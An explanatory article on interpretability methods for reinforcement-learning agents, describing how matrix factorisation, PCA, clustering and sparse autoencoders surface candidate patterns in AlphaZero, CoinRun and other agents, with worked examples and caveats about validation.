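# Automated search for patterns inside reinforcement learning agents, as a guide to manual study

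## What is being searched inside an RL agent, and why let a machine search first?

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a system, called an agent, learns by trial and reward. The agent observes an environment, chooses an action, receives a numerical reward and observes what comes next. In most current work the agent is a neural network, a large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers (its weights), and training gradually changes those weights so that the agent collects more reward. Nobody writes the resulting strategy down, so anyone who wants to know how the agent chooses its actions has to look inside the network, which contains far more than a person can read. Researchers therefore often let an algorithm search the network's internal numbers for regularities, and then study a few of the results by hand.

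In the Atari game Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. An RL agent playing the game receives the latest screen images. Its policy gives a probability to each possible action, such as 0.8 to moving the paddle left, 0.15 to keeping still and 0.05 to moving right. Its value function estimates the reward still to come, which is high while the ball bounces above the bricks and low when the ball is about to drop past the paddle. Distant rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the value function estimates the average of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₖ is the reward k steps after the present one. A rollout is a recorded run of the agent playing, with its observations, actions and rewards.

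Each layer of the network computes weighted sums of the previous layer's numbers and usually sets negative results to zero. The numbers the layers compute for a given input are called activations. They change with every frame, while the weights stay fixed after training. Convolutional networks, which suit images and game boards, apply the same small set of weights at every position, and the results form a map of the whole input, called a channel. A channel in a Breakout agent might have large activations wherever the ball is and values near zero elsewhere, but researchers have to inspect the activations to find out.

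### Two networks

Much of the work on searching inside agents concerns two networks of very different size. The larger belongs to AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, which learns by playing against itself. AlphaZero combines a neural network with a tree search that repeatedly uses it to evaluate positions. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, studied the chess network without the tree search.

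That network's input is a stack of 119 maps of the board, which encode where the pieces stand now and where they stood over the previous seven half-moves, together with details such as castling rights. Twenty blocks of convolutional layers follow. Each block after the first copies the activations it receives, adds a correction, and sets negative results to zero:

zₗ = max(0, zₗ₋₁ + gₗ(zₗ₋₁))

Here zₗ denotes the activations after block l, and gₗ the correction that the block's layers compute. Because of the copying, much of what is present after one block remains after the next. Each block outputs 256 channels of 8 × 8 squares, or 16,384 activations, so the twenty blocks produce 327,680 for a single position. After the last block, the network splits into a policy head, which assigns probabilities to 4,672 encoded moves, and a value head, which predicts the result of the game.

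A search needs many positions. McGrath and colleagues used up to 100,000 for each of their trained predictors, and 100,000 positions produce 1.6 billion activations in a single block. A person looking at one activation per second, day and night, would need about 52 years to see them all.

The smaller network plays CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent runs and jumps past buzzsaws, enemies and lava to reach a coin at the end of the level. A program generates each level at random, so the agent cannot rely on a memorised route. The network takes in one colour image of 64 × 64 pixels. It has five convolutional layers, the first with 16 channels and the others with 32 each, then two layers with no spatial arrangement, and ten outputs, one for the value function and nine for the actions. The coin is the only reward, so the value function is in effect a discounted probability of finishing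 the level. With γ = 0.999, a coin 1,000 steps away counts about 37 per cent as much as one within reach. The network has no memory and a single image cannot show motion, so the game draws the agent's speed in the upper left corner as two small shaded squares. After some two billion steps of training, the agent failed about one level in 200.

### What a mechanistic account has to deliver

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain how a network computes its behaviour, rather than only describe that behaviour ("the agent slows down before saws"). *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) sets a practical standard for understanding a mechanism: that understanding should let someone predict what the network will do, even on arbitrary inputs, or reach another practical goal, such as controlling the network more precisely. The end product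 is often a circuit, a set of connected parts of the network that together carry out one identifiable computation. In a platform-game agent, a circuit might start with channels that respond to a saw, combine the saw's position with the agent's speed in a later layer, and raise the probability of jumping.

A single unit in a network may respond to several unrelated things, in which case it is called polysemantic. This is why studying units one at a time to find what each responds to, as early researchers did, often fails. In the CoinRun network, for example, one pattern in the third convolutional layer, almost wholly within a single channel, responds strongly to coins but also to the white square in the upper left corner that marks full speed to the right. Coins never appear on the left of the screen, so later layers could tell the two apart by position, but a person who saw only the size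 of the activation could not.

Conversely, one concept may be spread over many units, none of which tracks it well. A common explanation for both problems is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network can represent more features than it has dimensions as long as each feature is rarely active. On this view, a feature is a direction in activation space, meaning a particular weighted combination of units. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature's geometry less strictly, but also requires that the feature's activation help predict whether the concept is present, and that changing the activation change the behaviour that goes with the concept.

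The best reason for letting a machine search first is that there are too many directions to check by hand. A person could look through 256 channels one by one, but any mixture of those channels is a direction, so some procedure has to propose which mixtures to examine.

### From recorded activations to a circuit

In outline the work runs as follows, though researchers rarely get through it in one pass.

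1. Record. The researcher lets the agent play, or feeds it a fixed set of positions, and stores the activations of one or more layers alongside the observations and actions.
2. Search. An algorithm looks for regularities in the stored table. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which approximates the table as sums of a few non-negative factors, is one such algorithm.
3. Rank. The researcher orders the results, for instance by how strongly the policy or the value function depends on each.
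4. Inspect. A person looks at the frames or positions in which a pattern is strongest and at those in which it is absent.
5. State a hypothesis. It has to be specific enough to fail, such as "this direction responds to saws ahead, and the agent relies on it to time its jumps".
6. Intervene. The researcher changes the activations or weights in question and measures what the agent then does.
7. Trace the circuit. The last job is to find which earlier parts of the network produce the pattern and which later parts make use of it.

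The first three steps make up the screening, which produces a list of candidate patterns. Sharkey and colleagues divide the same work into three stages (decomposition, description and validation) and stress that it is a cycle. When a hypothesis fails, the researcher goes back and improves either the hypothesis or the way the network was divided. Some automation is possible in the later steps too. Existing programs can identify the components involved in a chosen task, but a person still has to work out what those components do. Sharkey and colleagues judge that automating today's methods from end to end would not give satisfactory explanations.

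The other argument for screening is that mechanistic analysis takes computing power, researchers' time and complicated experiments, as Barez and colleagues point out, and may still find only one of several mechanisms behind a behaviour. McGrath and colleagues used automated tests partly to decide whether to study AlphaZero more deeply. They reasoned that if nothing in the network had corresponded to human chess concepts, further investigation would probably not have been worthwhile.

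Every search method is limited in the patterns it can find. A probe, a simple model trained to predict a named concept from activations, can find only concepts that someone thought to label. NMF needs no labels, but it cannot return more factors than the user requests. An empty result may therefore mean that the agent lacks the pattern or that the method could not represent it.

### Exploratory and confirmatory work

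Steps 1 to 5 are exploratory. The researcher looks at the data in any way that seems promising to form a hypothesis. Step 6 is confirmatory. The researcher tests a prediction of the hypothesis on data that played no part in suggesting it, ideally using fresh rollouts and an intervention whose expected effect was recorded beforehand. The same frames cannot be used for both. If a researcher names a pattern "saw detector" after looking at its twenty strongest frames, finding saws in those frames adds no new evidence.

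It is easy to mistake a hypothesis for a conclusion because explanations are so easy to find. Sharkey and colleagues note that strongly activating examples often suggest a plausible meaning even for arbitrarily chosen directions. They also cite a study of the language model BERT in which people read dramatically different meanings into the same directions depending on which collection of texts the examples came from. They think researchers in the field have commonly mistaken hypotheses for conclusions, and published papers seldom help readers notice, since most present the final description and leave out failed attempts.

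Probes are also exploratory, because a probe may succeed on activations that have no influence on the output. *Post-Hoc Approaches to Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents*, an overview of the field, gives similar advice about attribution, which divides a network's output into contributions from its inputs or activations. Attribution has produced misleading explanations of agents, so it is probably best used to generate hypotheses that other methods then test.

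### What is different about agents

Most of this applies to any neural network. Three further difficulties come with agents in particular.

An agent's behaviour determines what data can be searched. A researcher can choose which pictures to give an image classifier, but a rollout contains only the situations the agent reaches. Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016), in *Graying the black box*, studied an agent for Seaquest, an Atari game in which a submarine rescues divers while its oxygen runs down. Their agent never explored the bottom of the screen and never collected more than two divers, so no search of its rollouts could show how the network would respond to three. Behaviour also changes during training, so two versions of an agent produce different data, and a difference between their activations may come from the games rather than the networks. McGrath and colleagues avoided this by running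 every version of AlphaZero on the same collection of human games. Differences in activations then come from the networks, but the positions come from human play, and AlphaZero might have steered the games elsewhere.

Successive frames resemble one another, so a thousand frames from one game hold far less information than a thousand frames from a thousand games. A search that treats frames as independent can give too much weight to whatever lasted a long time. During training, AlphaZero's developers drew about 30 positions from each game on average because neighbouring positions are strongly correlated.

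An agent's behaviour may also make sense only over dozens of steps, while most methods examine one input at a time. Barez and colleagues describe the same gap in language model research, where most methods for finding circuits explain a single output, and behaviour that unfolds over many outputs remains hard to summarise. Where to look for a plan depends on the agent's design. The CoinRun network has no memory, so it must compute any plan afresh from each image. AlphaZero does part of its looking ahead in the tree search, outside the network.

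### The first searches

Zahavy and colleagues made one of the earliest attempts to search an agent's activations systematically. They studied deep Q-networks, agents that estimate the future reward for each possible action and normally take the action with the highest estimate. For each of three Atari games, they recorded 120,000 game states and the 512 activations of the last hidden layer for each state. They then used the t-SNE algorithm to map the states, placing those with similar activations close together. The team that introduced deep Q-networks had already made such maps in 2015. Zahavy and colleagues coloured the points by properties such as the ball's position or the oxygen level, and examined the clusters by hand.

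On the Breakout map, three clusters belonged to a phase in which the agent dug a tunnel through the left side of the wall. Once the agent entered these clusters, it stayed in them until the tunnel was finished, then moved to others in which it kept the ball above the bricks. This two-stage plan was visible in the activations, although the network had been given no information about stages. Another cluster held the results of an emulator bug that the researchers had not been looking for, which sometimes let the ball through an unfinished tunnel.

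They also automated the grouping with a modified version of K-means. Ordinary clustering methods assume that data points are independent, but the states in a rollout are not, so the modified version assigns each state to a cluster by its neighbours in time as well as its own position. The clusters largely matched the ones they had drawn by hand for Breakout. As a check, they built 10,000 models from random clusters, and none scored better than the chosen model on all of their criteria.

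The clusters are real groupings of situations. They show which moments of play the last layer represents similarly, but not which parts of the network produce that similarity. They can also show that the activations encode a distinction while leaving unclear how the agent uses it. In Seaquest, for example, the map separated states in which the agent had picked up a diver from states in which it had not, yet having a diver did not raise the agent's estimate of future reward, and the agent sometimes shot at divers as if they were enemies.

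The next studies decomposed the activations themselves instead of grouping game states. In 2020, researchers applied NMF to the channels of the CoinRun network and obtained patterns for coins, saws and enemies, which they could follow frame by frame through a rollout. A year later, McGrath and colleagues searched automatically for named chess concepts across every block and many stages of training. They also made preliminary use of NMF, which didn't require them to choose concepts in advance. The natural next step for a newcomer is to apply NMF to the activations of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine of the same general kind, and try to interpret some of the factors.

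Researchers can follow a pattern through training with rough automated measures or careful experiments, but repeating the experiments on dozens of saved versions of a network is seldom practical. A rough measure becomes more acceptable once it agrees with the rigorous methods on the fully trained model. It can then reasonably be used on earlier versions too, though it may still disagree with those methods early in training, so a few spot checks along the way are worthwhile.

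## How does matrix factorisation turn activations into candidate patterns?

Non-negative matrix factorisation rewrites one large table of activations as the product of two smaller tables. One lists a few recurring combinations of channels, called factors, and the other records how strongly each factor is present at each place in each input. The factors are the candidate patterns, and finding them requires no labels or knowledge of the game. The method suits AlphaZero and the CoinRun agent because their layers set negative results to zero, so the table contains no negative numbers.

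### From 10,000 positions to 36 factors

McGrath and colleagues factorised each of AlphaZero's twenty blocks separately. For one block they proceeded as follows.

1. Build the table. They ran the network on 10,000 randomly selected positions and cut the block's output for each position into 64 rows, one per square. Each row holds the 256 channel activations at that square. Stacking the rows gives a table Z with 640,000 rows and 256 columns.
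2. Choose the number of factors, K. They used 36.
3. Fit. An algorithm finds a table of weights W (640,000 × 36) and a table of factors F (36 × 256), with no negative number in either, that make ‖Z − WF‖² as small as possible. This is the sum of the squared differences between the real activations and their reconstruction.
4. Draw. For any one position, a factor has 64 weights. Arranged as an 8 × 8 grid and laid over the board, they show where the factor is strong.

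For a position outside the original 10,000, the factors stay fixed and the algorithm solves only for the weights. W and F together hold about 23 million numbers, compared with 164 million in Z, so the algorithm cannot copy the table and has to rely on combinations of channels that recur on many squares.

A small case shows the arithmetic. Suppose that a layer has three channels and two factors, (2, 0, 1) and (0, 3, 1). Three squares with the weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 1) then have these activations:

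- 1 × (2, 0, 1) + 0 × (0, 3, 1) = (2, 0, 1)
- 0 × (2, 0, 1) + 1 × (0, 3, 1) = (0, 3, 1)
- 2 × (2, 0, 1) + 1 × (0, 3, 1) = (4, 3, 3)

The algorithm receives only the three rows on the right and has to recover the rest. It can do so here because, with two factors, only one non-negative solution fits exactly, apart from the order and scale of the factors. Doubling a factor and halving its weights leaves their product unchanged, so weights are not comparable between factors until someone puts the factors on a common scale. Both factors contribute to the third channel, so someone who watched only that channel would see it respond to two different things.

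However, recovery depends on the data. Suppose the first two squares are missing and the table holds only (2, 3, 2), which contains each factor once, and (4, 3, 3). The algorithm can then return those two rows as the factors with no error, even though each is a mixture of the original patterns. According to Barez and colleagues, NMF has a unique solution under assumptions such as separability, which requires every feature to appear in at least one nearly pure example. If an agent never meets one kind of object without another beside it, the factors may blend the two, no matter how many frames the researcher collects.

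Most programs fit the tables by repeated correction. They fill W and F with random positive numbers and then alternate between two updates, in which ⊙ and the fraction line work entry by entry:

W ← W ⊙ (ZFᵀ) / (WFFᵀ)

F ← F ⊙ (WᵀZ) / (WᵀWF)

Each update multiplies non-negative numbers by ratios of non-negative numbers, so the factors stay non-negative. The updates never increase the error, but they can stop at a solution that is only locally best, so a different random start may lead to different factors.

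NMF's results are readable because it allows no negative numbers. With negative weights, one factor could cancel part of another, and a person would have to track both to know what either stood for. In NMF, a factor can only add activation, so each tends to correspond to a part of the whole.

A drawback of minimising squared error is that it favours large or frequent patterns. A pattern that appears on a few squares in 10,000 positions contributes almost nothing to the total error, so the factorisation can miss it even if the agent's choice of move depends on it.

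### The AlphaZero factors

McGrath and colleagues computed 36 factors for each of twenty blocks and published all 720 online. The clearest examples are of diagonal moves. One series of factors marks the squares that the player to move can reach diagonally, and another does the same for the opponent. In the first block, the marked moves cover at most three squares and go only towards the upper right of the board. Longer moves appear over the following blocks.

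The growth is gradual because each convolution combines a square only with its immediate neighbours, so information travels one square per convolution and two per block. The network therefore needs several blocks to compute a bishop's seven-square path from corner to corner.

The weight of one factor in the third block rises with the number of opposing pieces that can move to a square, which would help in judging whether an exchange of pieces pays off. Another factor appears to mark good moves for the player whose turn it is. In one position, it is strong on a square where the opponent has left a queen undefended. McGrath and colleagues suggest only that this factor may be involved in choosing a move. The drawing alone cannot confirm this, because it would look the same if the policy head ignored the factor.

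Most of the factors in later blocks remained unexplained. McGrath and colleagues offer three possible reasons:

- The number of factors may be wrong.
- The activations at a square may no longer concern that square. The drawing step assumes that they do, and the network's design favours it, since every block has the shape of a chessboard and copies its input forward. But nothing forces the network to keep to the arrangement.
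- A factor may stand for something too complex to understand without reference to the earlier factors that feed it.

The third possibility is hard to test with NMF alone. Each block has its own factorisation, so factor 7 in one block has no particular relation to factor 7 in the next, and researchers have to find connections between blocks by other means. McGrath and colleagues call such methods an important priority.

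They are also cautious about the factors they could interpret. Their interpretations hold in most of the randomly selected positions in the online collection, but they regard an interpretation as definitive only after quantitative validation, ideally by changing the input and measuring the result. They present selected examples and don't report how many factors were readable, so their work shows that NMF can find meaningful patterns in a strong chess network, but not how often it does.

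### Correlating activations with the board

McGrath and colleagues paired NMF with a simpler method that leaves the channels unmixed. For a single activation z, they calculated its covariance with each part of the board input:

cov(z, x) = E[zx] − E[z]E[x]

Here x is 1 when a given kind of piece stands on a given square and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over 1.4 million positions from grandmaster games. They then drew all the pieces with positive covariance on one board, making the more strongly related pieces more opaque. The resulting board shows which pieces tend to be on which squares when the activation is large.

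The more usual approach is to compute a gradient, which measures how the activation responds to a tiny change in the input. McGrath and colleagues avoided gradients because a chess piece is either on a square or not, and the network has never received a position containing a fraction of a piece.

Since x is either 0 or 1, the formula simplifies to p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀), where p is the share of positions with that piece on that square, and m₁ and m₀ are the average activations with and without it. Suppose an activation averages 5 with the piece and 1 without. If the piece stands there in 20 per cent of positions, the covariance is 0.16 × 4 = 0.64. If it stands there in 1 per cent, the covariance is about 0.04, although the activation responds just as strongly. The maps therefore favour common placements, and some pieces appear on them because of habits in human play and have no direct connection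 to what the activation responds to.

In the first block, the activations aligned with the central square e4 mostly correspond to small groups of pieces around it. A few correspond to how pieces move. One is large when a bishop or a queen, which can both move any distance diagonally, is on a particular square. Another combines two patterns, a diagonal mover on d5 and a piece on e3 that moves along ranks and files.

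McGrath and colleagues also followed activations in the same place through all twenty blocks. Because of the copying between blocks, an activation can carry the same information to the end or change on the way, and they found an example of each. One, which they call a persistent detector, responds to opposing central pawns in both the first block and the twentieth. They point out that the policy head needs information about where the pieces are to assign probability to legal moves. The other is an evolving detector. In the first block it responds to an opposing light-squared bishop in the centre, later to an opposing pawn on e4, and in the last blocks to a knight on c3 that attacks e4.

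The covariance method does little to shorten the list a person has to read, because it produces one map per activation, or 327,680 for the whole network. It is more useful as a second view of channels that NMF or another search has already picked out. McGrath and colleagues leave open how these single activations combine into concepts spread across a whole block.

### Sixteen patterns from CoinRun

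The researchers who studied the CoinRun agent built their table the same way, with one row for each location in each frame and one column for each channel. They took a few thousand frames from the agent's play, spaced well apart so that neighbouring frames did not dominate. For each factor, they displayed the patches of screen where it was strongest and limited how many could come from the same location.

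They had first tried starting from random noise and adjusting the pixels until a chosen unit responded strongly, a method that works well on image classifiers. On the CoinRun network, it produced only featureless clouds of colour. They attribute this to the game requiring little visual ability, so the agent can recognise a saw from a small configuration of pixels. This shortcut works on real frames but behaves unpredictably on artificial ones. Real frames were therefore the better guide to what a factor responds to.

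In the third of the five convolutional layers, they set the number of factors to 16 and labelled each factor by hand. The labels include coins, saws, steps, walls that face left, the corners and edges of boxes, and the two ends of platforms. Four labels contain the word "or", such as "Buzzsaw obstacle or platform", and one of those ends in a question mark. Several factors are near duplicates, with two for the right end of a platform and at least two for the left.

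A label based on the strongest patches can miss a second meaning, because it relies on a few examples with little context. The researchers therefore made another display by finding, for each location on the screen, the frame with the strongest response there. This display showed that the coin factor also responded to the speed indicator in the upper left corner.

Most of these factors were close to "one-hot", meaning that nearly all of a factor's weight fell on a single channel. NMF had in effect selected 16 of the layer's 32 channels, and a person could have looked through all 32. The argument that a machine must search the mixtures is therefore weak for this layer, but it is stronger for AlphaZero, whose blocks have eight times as many channels. The researchers later got more relevant patterns from CoinRun by applying NMF to attributions, which take into account how much each activation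 matters to the output.

### When are the factors readable?

The CoinRun researchers found factors in the third layer much easier to interpret than those in any other layer. Lower layers seemed to consist mostly of memorised colour configurations, and higher ones of mixtures of objects that were difficult to decipher. The researchers noticed that the third layer represents the locations of objects, and that the game randomises the layout of objects from level to level, while its handful of visual patterns and few simple rules stay the same.

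From this they formed the diversity hypothesis, which is that a network will usually develop readable features at some level of description, such as that of objects, if and only if its training was varied enough at that level. The "only if" half has the clearer rationale, because an agent that sees the same few situations can memorise them and doesn't need to develop features that apply to new ones. They expect the "if" half to hold very often, but not always. Diversity isn't sufficient on its own, since a feature must also be relevant to the task.

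To test the hypothesis, they trained agents on fixed sets of between 100 and 100,000 levels, two agents for each size. Two researchers, who were not told the sizes, then independently scored eight features per agent from the attribution version of NMF. A feature scored well if it consistently picked out the same kind of object and its effect on the value function made sense. The table gives averages and ranges calculated from the published scores.

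| Training levels | Unseen levels completed (mean) | Features judged interpretable (mean) | Lowest and highest of the four scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% | 3.75% – 52.5% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% | 6.25% – 22.5% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% | 10% – 21.25% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% | 23.75% – 45% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% | 53.75% – 90% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% | 75% – 90% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% | 70% – 96.25% |

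The overall rise is too large to be explained by noise in the scoring, but the individual figures are rough. For one of the agents trained on 100 levels, one researcher judged 52.5 per cent of the features interpretable and the other 8.75 per cent. Without the higher score, the average for 100 levels would be 9 per cent instead of 20, and the odd dip at 300 levels would disappear.

The agents trained on 100 levels completed more than 99.9 per cent of those levels. In one of these agents, the value function rose smoothly as the agent approached the coin, as though it had memorised how many steps were left, and the features focused on irrelevant background objects. High performance on the training levels therefore doesn't indicate that NMF will return interpretable features. Performance on unseen levels is a better guide, since in the table it improves along with the share of interpretable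 features.

The researchers list several weaknesses. The scorers could guess something about the number of levels from how smooth the value function looked. The work was tedious, and the researchers stopped once the trend seemed clear, which introduces selection bias. They describe the results as primarily illustrative and the hypothesis as "highly unproven". One of their experiments also fits the hypothesis poorly. When they retrained the agent on a version of the game with randomly generated graphics to increase visual diversity, their attempts to generate images from noise worked no better.

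The network's design also matters. The CoinRun network was an existing design simplified to make it easier to interpret, and the most important change seemed to be cutting the convolutional layers from twelve to five. With five, the features for objects were concentrated in one layer instead of being spread over several and mixed with less readable ones. The simplified design also removed the connections that copy activations forward. AlphaZero is deep and has these connections, so success on CoinRun is a poor guide to how many factors someone will be able to read in a chess network.

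### Principal components and clusters

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the most familiar alternative to NMF. It finds the direction in which the activations vary most, then the direction at right angles to the first in which they vary most, and so on. PCA is fast and gives the same answer every time. On the three rows of the earlier example, it gives roughly (0.84, 0.23, 0.50) and (0.34, −0.93, −0.14). These two directions reproduce the variation in the table perfectly, but neither resembles either of the original factors, (2, 0, 1) and (0, 3, 1). PCA could not have returned both factors because they are not at right angles to each other.

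Barez and colleagues make the same objection about real networks, where features often overlap or correlate, and where much of what is interesting depends on context and has little effect on overall variance. In a recent benchmark they cite, PCA did worse than most other methods at both detecting concepts in language models and steering the models' output.

Structure in a PCA plot may also not come from training. *Analyzing the Hidden Activations of Deep Policy Networks* (2021) describes agents that learned to pick up an object, some from full images and others from a compressed code of the image. The researchers recorded three successful episodes and used PCA to project the hidden activations into three dimensions. For the agents that received the code, an untrained network with random weights gave a plot about as structured as the trained network's, but this was not the case for the agents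 that received images. The likely explanation is that the code was already well organised and even random weights preserved much of that organisation. NMF has no built-in way to prevent this problem either.

Clustering assigns each row to one group, as Zahavy and colleagues did with whole game states, so it works poorly when patterns combine. Asked to divide the three example rows into two groups, K-means puts the closest pair, (2, 0, 1) and (0, 3, 1), together and leaves the mixture (4, 3, 3) on its own, so the two patterns that NMF separates end up in the same cluster.

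Another option is to cluster the neurons instead of the states. *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) links neurons in an RL policy that activate together, then looks for densely connected groups and compares them between differently labelled sets of data. These groups suggest which neurons belong together, while NMF also gives the proportions in which channels combine and allows one channel to take part in several factors, as the third channel does in the example.

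### Activations that can be negative

Many networks have layers that can produce negative activations, which ordinary NMF cannot represent. A researcher can shift the activations upwards or separate their positive and negative parts, but Barez and colleagues warn that this may distort their structure. They report that most work on such networks uses semi-NMF, which keeps the weights W non-negative but allows the factors F to contain negative numbers as well as positive ones. A factor can therefore lower some activations while raising others. Each factor is still either absent or present to some degree, which preserves much of NMF's readability.

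Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, applied semi-NMF to three language models. In the notation used above, their algorithm alternates between two updates:

F ← (WᵀW + λI)⁻¹WᵀZ

W ← W ⊙ √( ([ZFᵀ]₊ + W[FFᵀ]₋) / ([ZFᵀ]₋ + W[FFᵀ]₊) )

The first is ordinary least squares, with a small constant λ for numerical stability (I is the identity matrix). In the second, [X]₊ holds the positive entries of X and [X]₋ the absolute values of the negative ones, so the ratio and the weights are never negative. After each round, the algorithm keeps only the largest 1 per cent of the entries in each factor and sets the others to zero, which leaves a group of neurons small enough for a person to list.

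To test whether the factors were meaningful, Shafran and colleagues had a language model describe each factor from the texts that activated it most, then write new sentences with and without the described concept. More than three quarters of the factors responded more strongly to the sentences with the concept. The researchers also amplified individual factors while the model being studied was writing, and had a language model judge how clearly the concept came through and how fluent the text remained. On this second test, semi-NMF did better than sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that represent activations as a few features from a large learned dictionary. It also often matched or beat a method that was given labelled examples.

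The steering test is the stronger evidence, because it involves changing the network's activations and observing the output. But all the evidence comes from language models, with no more than 400 factors at a time. For a chess network such as Leela Chess Zero, ordinary NMF is enough if the chosen layer has no negative values, so this is worth checking first.

Semi-NMF has its own uniqueness problem. *Convex Efficient Coding* (2026) derives exact conditions under which a closely related method, a small network with non-negative hidden activity, recovers the true factors behind the data. Such results are reassuring in a simulation, where the true factors are known, but it is difficult to tell whether the conditions hold in a trained agent, where the researcher is still trying to find those factors.

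### Choosing the number of factors

*Nonnegative matrix factorization and the principle of the common cause* (2025) identifies the number of factors as the most important setting in NMF. Researchers cannot choose this number by minimising reconstruction error, because the lowest achievable error never rises as factors are added. With 256 factors for AlphaZero's 256 channels, each factor could be one channel, which would give zero error but no candidate patterns beyond the channels themselves.

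With too few factors, separate patterns merge. Shafran and colleagues did this deliberately by repeatedly factorising their factors into a smaller set. In GPT-2 Small, an early language model, factors for particular weekdays merged into broader factors for parts of the week, and then into one for days of the week in general.

Both levels of detail seem to be real. In GPT-2 Large, a larger model, the weekday factors shared a core of neurons, and each day also had some of its own. Shafran and colleagues found that amplifying the shared core raised the model's scores for all seven day names, while amplifying the neurons specific to Sunday raised the score for "Sunday" and lowered the other six. So there may be no single correct number of factors, K. A chess network might have one pattern for attacks in general and several for attacks by particular pieces, and which of them NMF returns would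 depend on K.

A sensible approach for a newcomer is to factorise one early block several times, with perhaps 10, 20, 40 and 80 factors and a few random starts for each, and to study the patterns that recur first. *Nonnegative matrix factorization and the principle of the common cause* reports that the features NMF extracts from images are stable under noise and changes of random start, which is encouraging, though activations may behave differently. A pattern that appears in only one run could still be real, but it is better left for later.

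## What do sparse autoencoders find in RL policies?

NMF gains nothing from having more factors than a layer has channels. If the superposition hypothesis is right, the layer may represent more features than it has channels, so some features would have to share a factor. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) avoids this limit because its learned dictionary can have more entries than the layer has channels, with only a few active at a time. Researchers have trained SAEs on agents for puzzles, Atari games and chess, and found features that correspond to pieces, moves and situations. They have also found many features that are never active, and in at least one agent the SAE did no better than the layer's original channels.

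### How an SAE works

Suppose a layer produces a vector h of d activations. An SAE with m dictionary entries, where m is larger than d, processes h as follows.

1. Encode. The encoder computes m numbers, f = max(0, Eh + c), where E is a table of weights and c a list of constants. These are the feature activations, and none of them can be negative.
2. Limit. Under a top-k rule, the SAE keeps the k largest feature activations and sets the others to zero. Other designs skip this step and use a penalty during training instead.
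3. Decode. Each dictionary entry has a direction, which is a list of d numbers. The decoder multiplies every direction by its feature activation and adds up the results, which gives the reconstruction ĥ = Df + b.

Researchers usually call the entries features, though each is only a candidate until someone tests it. In the version with a penalty, training adjusts E, D, c and b to minimise this sum over many recorded vectors:

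‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second adds a penalty for each active feature, so a larger λ leaves fewer active. The directions normally have a fixed length of one. Otherwise, training could lengthen the directions and shrink the feature activations, which would lower the penalty without reducing the number of active features.

A layer with two units shows why a larger dictionary helps. Suppose it represents three features, with the directions a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1) and c = (0.6, 0.8). If c alone is present with strength 5, the activations are (3, 4), which both 5c and 3a + 4b reproduce exactly. NMF with two factors would typically return a and b and describe this input as a mixture. With three factors it could include c, but its objective would not favor 5c, since both descriptions have zero error. The SAE's penalty does favor 5c, because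 it is 5λ for 5c and 7λ for the mixture. A top-k rule with k = 1 allows only 5c. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) makes the same argument for robot policies, where a dictionary larger than the layer leaves room for a separate direction for each quantity the policy tracks.

The penalty also makes activations slightly too small. With λ = 1, the total loss is lowest when the activation for c is 4.5, not 5, because the small error adds less to the loss than the reduced penalty removes. This effect is called shrinkage, and top-k rules avoid it.

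The preference for few features is an assumption about the network. If the agent really had a at strength 3 and b at strength 4, the SAE would still represent this as 5c. Barez and colleagues consider it fairly well established that dictionary learning can recover features if they are sparse directions of this kind, but a particular agent's features may not be.

Unlike ordinary NMF, an SAE can use directions with negative entries, so it works on any layer, and its encoder handles a new input in a single pass.

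### An agent that has to guess the rule

In the Game of Hidden Rules, a player clears a board by putting each object into one of four buckets, and learns only whether the game accepts or rejects each move. Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, trained an agent on two hidden rules that depend on an object's shape:

| Shape | Bucket under rule 1 | Bucket under rule 2 |
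|---|---|---|
| Circle | 0 | 1 |
| Star | 1 | 3 |
| Square | 2 | 0 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 |

The game picks one of two rules at the start of each episode, and the agent cannot see which. No move is correct under both rules, so the first time the agent tries a move that fits one of them, the result reveals the rule. A perfect player would guess wrong once in half of all episodes and make no other mistakes. With nine objects on the board, that is about 0.056 errors per object.

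The agent is a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. It has six layers and reads the current board and up to eight earlier rounds with their outcomes. It first chooses an object by its coordinates and then a bucket. Tan and colleagues first trained it to imitate a program's successful moves, mainly so that it would produce valid moves, and then trained it with reinforcement learning for 10,000 episodes. They froze the weights before recording any rollouts, so any adaptation within an episode comes from the history the agent reads.

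In the example rollouts that Tan and colleagues present, the agent starts with a move that fits rule 2, such as putting a triangle in bucket 2. If the game accepts the move, the agent keeps following rule 2. If not, it puts the triangle in bucket 3 and follows rule 1 from then on. Tan and colleagues do not measure how often the agent uses this strategy.

They then trained an SAE on the 256 activations at each point where the agent chooses a coordinate or a bucket, and scored it on 10,000 held-out activation vectors. There were eight concepts to match, namely the four shapes and four buckets the agent might be choosing. The scores depend on three definitions:

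- The precision of a feature for a concept is the share of cases with the feature active in which the concept is present.
- The recall for a concept is the share of cases with the concept present in which at least one sufficiently precise feature is active. The threshold in the table below is a precision of 0.8.
- Group precision is the share of cases with at least one of those features active in which the concept is present.

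| Concepts | Recall | Group precision |
|---|---|---|
| Shapes | 0.785 | 0.722 |
| Buckets | 1.000 | 0.513 |
| All eight | 0.892 | 0.617 |

Whenever the agent chooses a given bucket, at least one feature in that bucket's group is active. But when at least one feature in the group is active, the agent chooses that bucket only about half the time, even though each feature on its own is right at least 80 per cent of the time.

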